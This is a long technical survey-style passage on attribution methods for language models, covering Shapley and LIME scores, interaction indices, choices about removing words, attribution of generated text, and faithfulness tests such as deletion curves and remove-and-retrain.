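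(n − 1) / [(number of ways to choose k words from n) × k × (n − k)]

Kernel SHAP gives infinite weight to the empty text and the full text, which forces the fit to match the model's output on both exactly. For a five-word sentence, the weight is 0.2 for each version with one or four words left and about 0.07 for each version with two or three. Nearly empty versions therefore get as much weight as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME favours versions close to the full sentence.

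Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit in small puzzles, and their answers agreed better with Shapley values than with LIME. In one puzzle, a patient's sickness score is 2 with both fever and cough, 5 with only one of them and 0 with neither. The Shapley value of each symptom is (5 − 3)/2 = 1. Yet if a patient with both symptoms loses the cough, the score rises from 2 to 5. So a positive Shapley value doesn't imply that removing the input feature would lower the output, though most readers would probably take it that way.

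### Why "bad" scores zero

The word "bad" lowers the output by 3 when "not" is absent and raises it by 3 when "not" is present. The two effects cancel in the average, so "bad" has a Shapley value of 0 even though it changes the output in both cases.

Scoring the pair separately gives its interaction, the part of the joint effect that the two words' separate effects do not account for: 2 − (−1) − (−3) + 0 = 6. The output of 2 is then the sum of −1 for "not", −3 for "bad" and 6 for the combination. Shapley values split the 6 equally between the words, which raises the score of "not" from −1 to 2 and that of "bad" from −3 to 0.

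| Method | "not" | "bad" | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 5 | 3 | no score |
| LIME, with the weights above | 3.8 | 1.8 | no score |
| Shapley values | 2 | 0 | no score |
| Separate effects and interaction | −1 | −3 | +6 |

In a longer text, the interaction of two words can depend on which other words are present. An interaction index therefore computes the same difference for every set T of other words and averages the results:

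v(T and both) − v(T and the first) − v(T and the second) + v(T)

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of such indices, including versions for groups of three or more words. They differ in how they weight the sets. For single words, Shapley weights give every size of set the same total weight, while Banzhaf weights give every individual set the same weight. A positive interaction means that the words have more effect together than separately, and a negative one usually indicates redundancy. For "superb" and "brilliant", the interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2.

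Real classifiers produce the same pattern. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) explained a positive prediction for a review containing "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words assigned positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", while a method that scores interactions between words identified "never fails" as a double negative.

### What counts as removing a word

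*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies such methods by how they remove input features, which model behaviour they explain and how they summarise each feature's influence. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) fits 26 existing methods into this scheme. Every number in the running example depends on how features are removed.

Take the version without "bad". Deleting the word leaves "The film was not", a fragment that few reviews would contain. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CafGa*, remove text this way. Kang and colleagues put a mask token in the gap, which suits BERT-type models. A fixed replacement such as "okay" brings in its own meaning, and "The film was not okay" is a complaint. One can also have a language model suggest substitutes, such as "good", "long" or "funny", and average the outputs. The score for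 "bad" then measures how it compares with the words that might have stood there, rather than with no word at all. (Unnatural versions also complicate the testing of attribution scores, and they make it possible to build models that deceive LIME and SHAP.)

Substitutes raise the question of whether they should fit the words that remain. Suppose a classifier adds 2 to its output if a text contains "Kong" and ignores "Hong". The two words always occur together, in half of all texts. For a text that contains both, there are two ways to define the output when only "Hong" is known:

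- Intervening: fill in the unknown word without regard to "Hong". "Kong" then appears half the time, and the average output is 1, the same as when neither word is known. The Shapley values are 1 for "Kong" and 0 for "Hong".
- Conditioning: fill in the unknown word as it occurs in texts that contain "Hong". "Kong" then always appears, and the output is 2. The Shapley values are 0.5 for each word.

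Conditioning thus gives credit to a word the classifier doesn't use, while intervening runs the classifier on texts that never occur. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two agree only if the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditioning but made the calculation feasible by assuming independence, which amounts to intervening.

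Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between intervening and conditioning depends on whether the aim is to explain the model or the world. To test explanations of a model, they trained one to predict loan defaults and set the applicants' top-scoring input features to average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they had ranked these features by intervening. In a second experiment, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and conditioning recovered more of those 40. Explaining a language model's prediction means explaining the model, so intervening is the better default. Conditioning can still reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for something its developers left out, such as a patient's sex.

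Replacing removed words with a language model's predictions moves a method towards conditioning on the remaining words. After "Hong", the language model would nearly always predict "Kong", so the classifier's output would rarely change and occlusion would give "Kong" a score near zero, even if it were the only word the classifier uses.

### Counting the runs

Keeping or removing each word in a text of n words gives 2ⁿ versions, and exact Shapley values require the model's output for each. That means 32 runs for five words, about a million for 20 and more than 33 million for 25, so exact calculation is practical only for a handful of units. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) calculated exact values for five components of an AI agent's instructions, which form 32 combinations.

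For longer texts, researchers estimate Shapley values by sampling. They can draw random orders, put the words back one by one in each order, and average what each word adds to the model's score. Kernel SHAP instead samples versions of the text with some words removed and fits its regression to them. Lundberg and Lee found that this took fewer model runs than sampling orders for similar accuracy. According to Boyle and colleagues, the SHAP software uses at most 2n + 2,048 versions for a text of n words, or 2,098 for a 25-word sentence.

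Interactions make the problem worse, because 100 words contain about 75 million groups of five. SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, assumes that only a few of these groups matter. It treats the model's output as a signal that varies with the pattern of masked words, and splits this signal into components, one for each group of words. The masking patterns come from error-correcting codes. These patterns sort the components into batches. If a batch contains only one large component, the way its sign changes from pattern to pattern identifies the words in its group. With 100 words and groups of up to five, this takes about 20,000 runs of the model. SPEX can handle about 1,000 input features, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction indices.

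Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of runs by a factor of about ten. They noticed that when a large group of words matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too. Decision trees are good at learning this pattern, so they trained a set of trees to predict the model's output from which words were masked, then used the trees to identify the interactions. Their main tests still used between 4,096 and 16,384 masked versions for a review of 256 words. The explanations predicted the model's outputs on new masked versions roughly 15 to 25 percent better than a linear model of single words. The evidence for nested interactions came from a small sentiment classifier and an image-captioning task, so the pattern may not hold in large generators.

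Butler and colleagues also cite a finding that SHAP scores predict such outputs worse than a constant guess at the average. The same is true in the running example. Adding up the Shapley values gives 0, 2, 0 and 2 for the four versions in the first table, while the actual outputs are 0, −1, −3 and 2. The squared errors sum to 18, compared with 13 for always guessing the average of −0.5. The definition of Shapley values ensures that they divide one output fairly, but it doesn't ensure that they predict the others well.

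The trees only approximate the model, so their errors carry over into the explanation. Thies and colleagues therefore estimate the interactions in those errors and add them back. Across 54 datasets, their method had lower error than ProxySPEX and an older regression method, whether the number of runs was small or large. The correction becomes noisier as texts and groups grow, so they recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features.

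All of this depends on important interactions being rare. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) supports this assumption by showing that the strongest 3 to 5 percent of interactions nearly reproduced language models' outputs on all masked versions of an input. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) points out that if only K interactions matter, the work can shrink from the order of 2ⁿ to n × K × log n. But even 3 percent of the 1,024 possible interactions among ten words is about 30, which is a lot to read for one short sentence. Kang and colleagues concede that going through interactions by hand is slow, and that SPEX can fail when interactions are not sparse.

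### Words, phrases or sentences

Scoring larger units, such as sentences, reduces n itself. A 300-word review may have only 12 sentences, which gives 4,096 versions with each sentence either kept or removed. But a score for a whole sentence doesn't show which part of it mattered.

PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the SHAP software, groups tokens into clusters and gives every token in a cluster the same score. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduces MExGen, a framework that scores sentences first and then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. MExGen also keeps the number of model runs proportional to the number of units (sentences, phrases or words) being scored. Its LIME variant uses ten altered versions of the input per unit and changes at most three units at a time. Its Shapley variant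 changes only units within two places of the one being scored, so it misses longer-range interactions.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the scores by removing the top-scored text, up to a fifth of the tokens, and measuring how much the output changed. The LIME variant beat PartitionSHAP in all five combinations of model and dataset. Plain occlusion within the same framework beat PartitionSHAP in three of the five, which suggests that choosing sensible units of text matters at least as much as the scoring formula. They also surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners and found no significant preference between scores for sentences only and scores that went down to phrases.

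Boyle and colleagues' tool, CafGa, lets the user choose the units of text to score. In their example, GPT-4o mini decides whether to recommend a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare to a customer who doesn't eat raw meat. Scores for whole sentences point to the two relevant ones. The imagined user then separates out phrases such as "signature and only dish", and Kernel SHAP scores them highly. The tool's fidelity measure, which tracks the output as text is removed or added back, rises from 0.77 to 0.96. The user concludes that the model reasoned correctly. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because high scores for two facts do not establish that the model combined them.

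In the first stage of the user study, ten people, six of them with machine-learning experience, used CafGa to create explanations for five types of task, including sentiment analysis and answering questions from several facts. Asked to rate how much it helped them understand the model on a seven-point scale, the experienced users gave it 5.8 on average and the novices 6.3, although the novices found it harder to use. In the second stage, four other people, all with machine-learning training, compared these explanations with ones from MExGen and PartitionSHAP and picked the most helpful of the three each time. They chose CafGa's explanation 64 percent of the time, MExGen's 28 percent and PartitionSHAP's 8 percent.

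Four judges is a very small sample, and they rated only how helpful the explanations seemed. Nobody tested whether they could predict the model's behaviour better after seeing them. People who pick their own units are also likely to choose phrases they already consider relevant, which would make the result look convincing whether or not it is faithful. The fidelity measure is meant to guard against this, but Boyle and colleagues admit that it is somewhat circular, since both the explanation and the test work by removing text.

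### When only the outputs are visible

Many commercial models are available only through an interface that returns text, perhaps with some probabilities. Users cannot compute gradients for these models, but they can still use every method in this section if they can turn the output into a number.

CafGa requests ten responses for each altered prompt and counts how many meet a condition, such as containing "no". Ten responses give only a rough estimate of the probability that a response meets the condition. If the true probability is 50 percent, the standard error is about 16 percentage points. At ten responses each, 2,098 versions of a 25-word sentence would take 20,980 requests. In practice, CafGa limits the number of versions to what it can process in a reasonable time.

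Monteiro Paes and colleagues instead measure how similar the new response is to the original one. For news summaries, a similarity measure based on word embeddings came closest to the ranking that they obtained from the model's own probabilities. (ContextCite, which traces generated answers to source passages, fits a sparse linear model much as LIME does but uses the probabilities.)

Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to GPT-4o mini, a closed model from 2024. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley heads away from the five people, and asked whether it is true or false that one should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1 percent of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that both occurrences of "trolley", in combination with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues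 suspect that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle. This explanation fits the scores well, but it remains a guess about what happened inside the model, because masking words can only show which words the answer depended on.

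## Attributing generated text

Explaining a classifier's label takes one row of scores, but explaining a generated sentence takes a table, with a column for each token the model wrote and a row for each token that came before it. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) presents a software library that computes such tables. In one of its examples, a model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", mistranslating "her" as "zijn" ("his"). In the column for "zijn", the English word "teacher" scored only 0.03, while "leraar" ("male teacher"), which the model had generated two words earlier, scored 0.13.

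Users of Inseq can include the model's own words among the rows or leave them out. Without them, "her" has the highest score for "zijn", at 0.21, and the table doesn't show that "leraar" may have caused the mistake. Both versions of the table are correct, but only the one with the model's own words can show how those words influenced the prediction.

### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen argues that scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the analyst has made five choices, which together form an Attribution Contract:

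- Score: the number to explain, such as a token's logit, its probability or the logarithm of its probability.
- What stays fixed: tokens that remain in the input but that the method doesn't vary. In Integrated Gradients, such a token keeps its real embedding along the whole path from the baseline.
- Target: a single token, a longer passage or the whole output.
- Generation process: writing from left to right, for example, or filling in masked positions over several rounds, as diffusion language models do.
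- Eligible input features: the parts of the input that can receive a score.

In Nguyen's example, the model answers the prompt *Translate to French: "The dog is black."* with "Le chien est noir." If every earlier token can receive a score, the scores for "noir" concentrate on "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely to come next. If "Le chien est" stays fixed and only the prompt tokens can receive scores, the scores concentrate on "black". A third option is to take the whole French sentence as the target and score the prompt against all four words together.

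Fixing the French words does more than hide their scores. Suppose the logit of "noir" gains 2 from "Le chien est" and 1 from "black", plus another 3 if anything marks the text as French (invented numbers). Either "Le chien est" or the word "French" in the prompt is enough for that. Integrated Gradients then gives:

| | "Le chien est" | "French" | "black" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 6 |
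| "Le chien est" fixed | not eligible | 0 | 1 | 1 |

"French" ranks above "black" in the first row and below it in the second, because the instruction adds nothing once three French words are already there. The total also changes, and now includes only what the prompt adds given those French words.

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for mistaking the first kind of score for the second. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and the scores for that fact fall mostly on the preceding words of the summary. These scores only show which words helped predict the next token, so they don't rule out the source document as a cause of the invention. To find out what in the document led to it, one has to hold the summary so far fixed and score the document. The repair might involve either how the model generates text or a misleading passage in the source, depending on the result.

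### What changing the contract does

To measure how much these choices matter, Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, as it answered 120 factual questions in at most 16 tokens each. When every earlier token could receive attribution, 29 percent of the attribution (ignoring signs) went to the model's own earlier tokens, 25 percent to the question, 10 percent to the system prompt, and 36 percent to formatting tokens, especially the first token, which is an attention sink. When Nguyen held the model's own tokens fixed, the ranking of the prompt tokens had a correlation of only 0.63 with the earlier ranking, where 1 would mean the same order, and nearly half of the top five tokens changed.

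Changing only the score had a similar effect. The correlation between rankings was 0.57 for the logit and the log-probability, 0.62 for the logit and the probability, and 0.47 for the log-probability and the probability. The logit and log-probability rankings can differ because a token's log-probability also depends on its competitors' logits. An input word that raises every logit equally therefore affects the logit but not the log-probability. The log-probability and probability rankings can differ, even though the two scores always rise together, because the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability times the probability itself. Points on the path where the probability is close to zero therefore contribute little to the probability's attribution.

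OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router in each layer sends every token to a few of the layer's many feed-forward blocks. Along the path from the baseline, the router can switch to different blocks. If the output jumps by 3 at such a switch, the gradients on either side don't include the jump, so the 3 is missing from the scores and completeness fails. On 60 of the questions, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output was 56 percent with 20 points on the path, 121 percent with 50 and 47 percent with 200. When Nguyen fixed the router's choices to the ones it makes for the real input, the gap was 37 percent with 50 points and 17 percent with 200.

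In Steerling-8B, a masked-diffusion model, the gap generally shrank as the number of points increased. Nguyen attributes this to the generation process, because this model's discrete choices stay fixed during attribution. The two models also differ in size, architecture and training data, so the comparison does not establish the cause.

The incomplete scores were still somewhat useful. In deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore the top-scored tokens first, the rankings beat random ones for 91 and 78 percent of the generated tokens, respectively. The size of the completeness gap was at most weakly related to how well a ranking did. However, beating a random order is a weak test, and all these figures come from one attribution method. The 29 percent figure comes from very short answers, and a model writing a long report would have far more of its own text to draw on. The framework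 also doesn't specify which contract to choose, which depends on what the person wants to know.

### Why this token and not that one

For the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Gradient times input typically gives the highest score to "from", the word just before the prediction. "From" does rule out most of the vocabulary, since the next word has to fit the grammar, but it doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking" to "crying" or "walking". Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, therefore explain the difference between two tokens' outputs. For occlusion, the formula is:

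contrastive score of a word = (drop in the target's logit without the word) − (drop in the alternative's logit without the word)

Suppose removing "from" lowers the logits of both "barking" and "crying" by 5, while removing "dog" lowers "barking" by 3 and "crying" by 0.5 (invented numbers). An ordinary explanation of "barking" scores "from" at 5 and "dog" at 3. A contrastive explanation subtracts the drop for "crying" from the drop for "barking", so "from" scores 0 and "dog" scores 2.5. In Yin and Neubig's example, "dog" raised "barking" relative to "crying", and "stop" raised it relative to "walking". The same subtraction works for gradients. It also removes one of the ambiguities that Nguyen found, because the difference between two logits always equals the difference between the two log-probabilities.

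Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself", where "teenagers" determines the correct pronoun. Contrastive scores generally ranked such words higher than ordinary scores did, and the advantage tended to grow with the distance between that word and the prediction. But the test assumes that GPT-2 relies on the word that determines the correct form grammatically, so it measures plausibility at least as much as faithfulness.

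They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4 percent of the time without an explanation, 64.0 percent with gradient times input and 65.6 percent with its contrastive version. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, the contrastive version raised their accuracy from 48.3 to 52.3 percent, which is still close to chance.

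### The whole distribution, and effects that gradients miss

A contrast between two tokens requires someone to name the alternative, but in a translation, many continuations may be acceptable. Of the three gradient norms that Liu and colleagues compute, which they call Jacobian Scopes, only Semantic Scope explains the logit of a chosen token. The other two need no chosen token:

- Fisher Scope explains the whole distribution. It finds the direction in which a small shift of the model's final vector changes the next-token probabilities most, and measures how far each input token can push the vector that way.
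- Temperature Scope explains confidence, using the length of the final vector. Doubling the length doubles all the logits, so logits of 2 and 1 become 4 and 2, and the favourite's probability rises from 0.73 to 0.88.

When a Llama model translated Dante, Fisher Scope traced "world" to the Italian word "mondo", and traced a phrase with no word-for-word equivalent to several Italian words. Fisher and Temperature Scope did surprisingly well in removal tests, given that the tests measured the probability of the correct token, which neither method targets. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model's likely predictions depend on the same words that shift the whole distribution. Attention sinks can inflate the scores of early tokens.

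*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* also asks which earlier tokens matter for one next token, but aims to include effects that a gradient misses. For example, f(x) = x² has a gradient of 0 at x = 0, although moving x to 2 raises the output to 4. The second derivative registers this curvature. HETA combines three quantities:

score = path weight × (0.5 × curvature + 0.5 × change in the next-token distribution when the token is masked)

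The path weight is based on attention and the vectors it carries, and includes only routes that end at the token being explained. Like a gradient norm, the score is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a word made the prediction more or less likely.

Pramanik and colleagues tested their method, HETA, by joining story passages to science passages that contained the answer to a question. An accurate method should attribute the answer mainly to the science passage. HETA scored 4.80 on GPT-J, compared with 3.60 for the next-best method. These figures are hard to interpret because the measure subtracts one share of the attribution from another. If the shares sum to 1, as the paper specifies, the result cannot exceed 1. HETA also scored highest in tests that altered the input, but it needs more time and memory than simpler methods, especially on long texts.

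### From one token to a whole statement

People usually want to know where a whole statement came from, and attributing it requires a rule for turning generated text into a number. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call such a rule a scalarizer. Captum, a general explanation library, uses the log-probability of the whole passage, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida. The user marks the name, city, state, job and pronoun as input features and supplies replacements, such as Seattle for Palm Coast, so that the altered prompts still read naturally.

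The model completed the prompt with golf, hiking and cooking as Dave's interests. "Palm Coast" scored +1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These scores add up to −0.07, so a single score for all three interests would make the city seem almost irrelevant. Nguyen classes Captum among the tools that typically explain the next token, and in which the model's own earlier words can receive scores. That description fits this use poorly, because here Captum explains a passage and scores only parts of the prompt.

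ContextCite does something similar for answers based on long documents. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, proceed as follows:

1. Split the supplied text into sentences.
2. Draw random subsets of the sentences, with every subset equally likely.
3. For each subset, compute the probability *p* that the model would generate the original statement, and convert it to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit.
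4. Fit a linear model that predicts this value from which sentences are present, using Lasso as in LIME but without weighting by distance. The model's weights are the scores.

Most statements depend on only a few sentences, so a small number of runs is often enough. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Random subsets also handle repetition better than leave-one-out does. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and either one alone, or both together, raises the output by 2. Leave-one-out scores both at 0, as it did "superb" and "brilliant". A linear fit to all four combinations of keeping and removing them gives each a score of 1, before Lasso shrinks it.

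Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite, using 32 runs, matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention weights and text similarity on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. When they planted malicious instructions in the supplied text, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95 percent of the time.

A high score means that a sentence helped cause the statement, but the sentence may not support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, a search for supporting evidence may find nothing, while ContextCite should point to the misread sentence. Ordinary citations are supposed to provide support, so ContextCite's scores are not equivalent to them.

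### Tracing influence through earlier sentences

When ContextCite explains a statement in the middle of an answer, it keeps the earlier part of the answer fixed, which can hide a source. If the model has already copied a number from the document into its second sentence, it can use that copy in its fifth, so removing the original from the document may have little effect on the fifth sentence.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces CAGE, which estimates how much each part of the prompt contributed to an output in total, both directly and through the text the model generated in between. CAGE uses an ordinary attribution method to score how much each earlier sentence contributed to each generated sentence. It then sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to sum to 1.

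Suppose a prompt has sentences A and B, and the model writes one reasoning step before its answer (invented numbers). The step draws 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B. The answer draws 0.1 on A, 0.3 on B and 0.6 on the step. CAGE passes the step's 0.6 back to the step's own sources:

- A: 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64
- B: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36

If we counted only direct influence, B would seem three times as important as A. For longer answers, the same calculation includes every chain of sentences that leads back to the prompt.

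Walker and Ewetz added CAGE to five attribution methods and tested them on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. When they removed the prompt sentences with the highest scores, the probability of the original output fell faster with CAGE than without it in all 80 comparisons in their main results. On maths problems padded with irrelevant sentences, CAGE usually spread credit more evenly over the sentences needed for the solution, but its best result was 0.64 out of 1.

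CAGE sets negative scores to zero, so it cannot show what counted against an answer. Walker and Ewetz accept this because signed scores can cancel or grow out of control as they pass along the chains. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) produces signed scores for a fixed response by passing finite changes, instead of gradients, back through the network. Following chains also works with other scoring methods. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite recursively to conversations with AI agents, which improved every measure for all four models tested. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) follows indirect influence in models that reason about images.

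Someone checking a model's reasoning may want to know how the steps depend on each other, as well as on the prompt. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) remove each part of the prompt and each reasoning step in turn, and record how the average log-probability of every later step changes. Each removal takes one run, which gives the effects on all later steps, so a prompt of 5 sentences followed by 20 steps needs about 25 runs. On school maths problems, the resulting scores did up to 15 to 30 percent better in removal tests than those from an earlier method that masks one sentence at a time.

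These runs score the text the model actually wrote. If a step had been missing, the model might have continued differently, perhaps by restating the step or reaching the same answer another way. Testing this requires generating new continuations, which Wei and colleagues avoid because it takes far more computation.

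## How attribution scores are tested and where they fail

Researchers have to test attribution scores indirectly because nobody has a list of the words a language model relied on. Most remove the words with the highest scores and measure how much the prediction changes. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two versions of this test for image classifiers, and other researchers soon adapted both to text.

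A deletion curve plots the probability of the predicted label as words are removed from the text, starting with the highest-scoring word. An insertion curve plots the same probability as the words are added to an empty text in the same order. If the scores are good, the deletion curve should drop quickly and the insertion curve should rise quickly. Researchers usually summarize each curve by the area under it, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

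In the earlier invented example, "The film was not bad", the probability of "positive" is 0.88 with both "not" and "bad" present, 0.05 with only "bad", 0.27 with only "not" and 0.50 with neither. Suppose the other three words have no effect. If the scores rank "not" first and "bad" second, the deletion curve runs 0.88, 0.05, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, which averages 0.49. A useless ranking that removes the words in reading order keeps the probability at 0.88 for three steps and averages 0.68. The insertion curves average 0.72 for the good ranking and 0.52 for the useless one.

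DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, use two related measures. Both apply to a rationale, which is the set of words that an explanation picks out:

comprehensiveness = p(label | full text) − p(label | text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(label | full text) − p(label | rationale alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency, despite its name, should be low. The example gives:

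| Rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| "bad" | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| "not" and "bad" | 0.38 | 0 |
| "The" | 0 | 0.38 |

"Not" alone gets more than twice the comprehensiveness of the whole phrase, because removing it leaves "bad", which by itself makes the label very unlikely. The whole phrase scores better only on sufficiency. To test a full set of scores, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the tokens as rationales and average the results.

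### Agreement with human highlights

ERASER also contains highlights that people made to justify each label. Comparing attribution scores with these highlights measures plausibility. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, a correct explanation will highlight the grass and so match a human outline of the cow poorly.

The two kinds of test can rank methods differently. For a film-review classifier built on BERT, DeYoung and colleagues found that attention weights agreed with the human highlights much better than LIME did, at 0.417 to 0.280 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Random scores got 0.259, so LIME was hardly better than chance. On comprehensiveness, LIME did better, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. LIME beat attention on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, while attention agreed better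 with people in five. Comprehensiveness favors LIME, though, because LIME fits its scores to the effects of removing words.

### Removal and retraining

The main objection to all removal tests is that a review with half its words missing is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the probability may drop because the text is broken, regardless of which words were removed.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be. When they blanked out a random 90 percent of the pixels in photographs, an image classifier's accuracy fell from about 77 percent to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.5 percent. Most of the information was evidently still there, but the original network had not been trained on such images.

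Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore retrains the model:

1. Compute attribution scores for every example in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-scored 10 percent of each example with an uninformative value, and repeat with larger shares up to 90 percent.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered dataset and measure their accuracy.
4. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random parts.

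Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than removing inputs at random. Two methods that combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image did far better, one by averaging the squared scores and the other by taking their variance. Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining matters with an artificial dataset in which 4 of the 16 inputs were informative. When they removed the uninformative inputs first, the original model's accuracy soon fell, as if the ranking had been good, but the retrained models lost no accuracy until informative inputs were removed.

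Even with retraining, redundancy can make an important word look unimportant. If "superb" and "brilliant" usually occur together, a retrained model can rely on whichever one remains, so removing the other seems harmless. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by masking some top-scored tokens, retraining the model, computing new scores and repeating the cycle. The paper tests this procedure, called Recursive ROAR, with four attribution methods on eight text datasets, using RoBERTa (a relative of BERT) and an older type of network with attention. Each method's faithfulness depended on the model and the task, so a good result on film reviews may not carry over to question answering.

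ROAR tests a retrained network, which Hooker and colleagues concede isn't the one whose predictions someone wanted explained. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the positions of the gaps can reveal the correct label. If an attribution method mostly marks the last sentence of negative reviews, a retrained classifier can learn that a gap at the end means "negative". *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to the blurriness of attribution maps, which is another reason not to read a ROAR ranking as a ranking of faithfulness. ROAR also requires so much computation that it is impractical for large language models. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

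### Keeping the same amount of text

A reply that takes less computation is to alter the input less. In *ReAGent* (2024), Zhao and Shan proposed setting each token's embedding to zero at random, with a probability that depends on the token's score. A token with a score of 0.8 has an 80 percent chance of being kept in the sufficiency test and an 80 percent chance of being zeroed in the comprehensiveness test. Each test then measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change.

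Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this design favors methods that give higher scores overall, because they keep more words, whether or not they are the right ones. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept about 80 words on average, compared with about 20 for the gradient methods. So random scores got 0.132 on this version of sufficiency, where higher is better, while Integrated Gradients got 0.089.

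Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average chance of keeping a word equals a fixed target. Suppose the target is 0.5, and one method scores two words 0.64 and 0.04 while another scores them 0.8 and 0.6. Taking square roots (α = 0.5) turns the first pair into 0.8 and 0.2, and squaring (α = 2) turns the second into 0.64 and 0.36. Both methods now keep half the words on average. Huang and Chan repeat this for 19 targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

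The Grad-ELLM paper compared eight attribution methods and random scores on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using three classification datasets and two generation datasets. On sufficiency, every method beat random scores on average, but none led clearly. On comprehensiveness, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average for both models (0.919 for Llama and 0.520 for Mistral). Random scores averaged 0.779 for Llama, better than attention weights, and 0.499 for Mistral, better than plain gradients. For Mistral on single-sentence reviews, random scores ranked above all eight methods. Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above roughly one half.

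Grad-ELLM's lead should be discounted because Huang and Chan chose how many layers it combines separately for each model and dataset, based on what scored best on these same measures. Results also depend heavily on the test. Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token's representation at a time, had the best average for Llama in an ordinary deletion test that measured how often the label flipped, but it finished just below random scores in the corrected comprehensiveness test. Huang and Chan also acknowledge that a text with zeroed embeddings is still not a text anyone would write.

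### Models trained for the test

Another way to meet the objection is to change the model so that text with missing words no longer differs from its training data. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this by including masked inputs in fine-tuning. The test then works like Recursive ROAR without the retraining. It masks the top-scored tokens, recomputes the scores, and repeats this until every token is masked. At each step, a separate check confirms that the masked text still resembles the training data. The scores count as faithful only if performance falls further than it does with random masking.

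*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* extends the idea to training from scratch and splits faithfulness into two conditions. Agreement means that the scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how changing the input affects the output. Validity means that the model's training covered such changes. Removing words from the input of an ordinary GPT-type model fails the validity condition, even if the scores accurately predict the effect.

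The model built on this plan, Steerling-8B, learned to fill in masked tokens in about 1.35 trillion tokens of text. The share of tokens masked varied from almost none to almost all. The model came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Its developers also built in a layer of human-readable concepts, and found that this layer reduced performance by a fixed amount as models grew.

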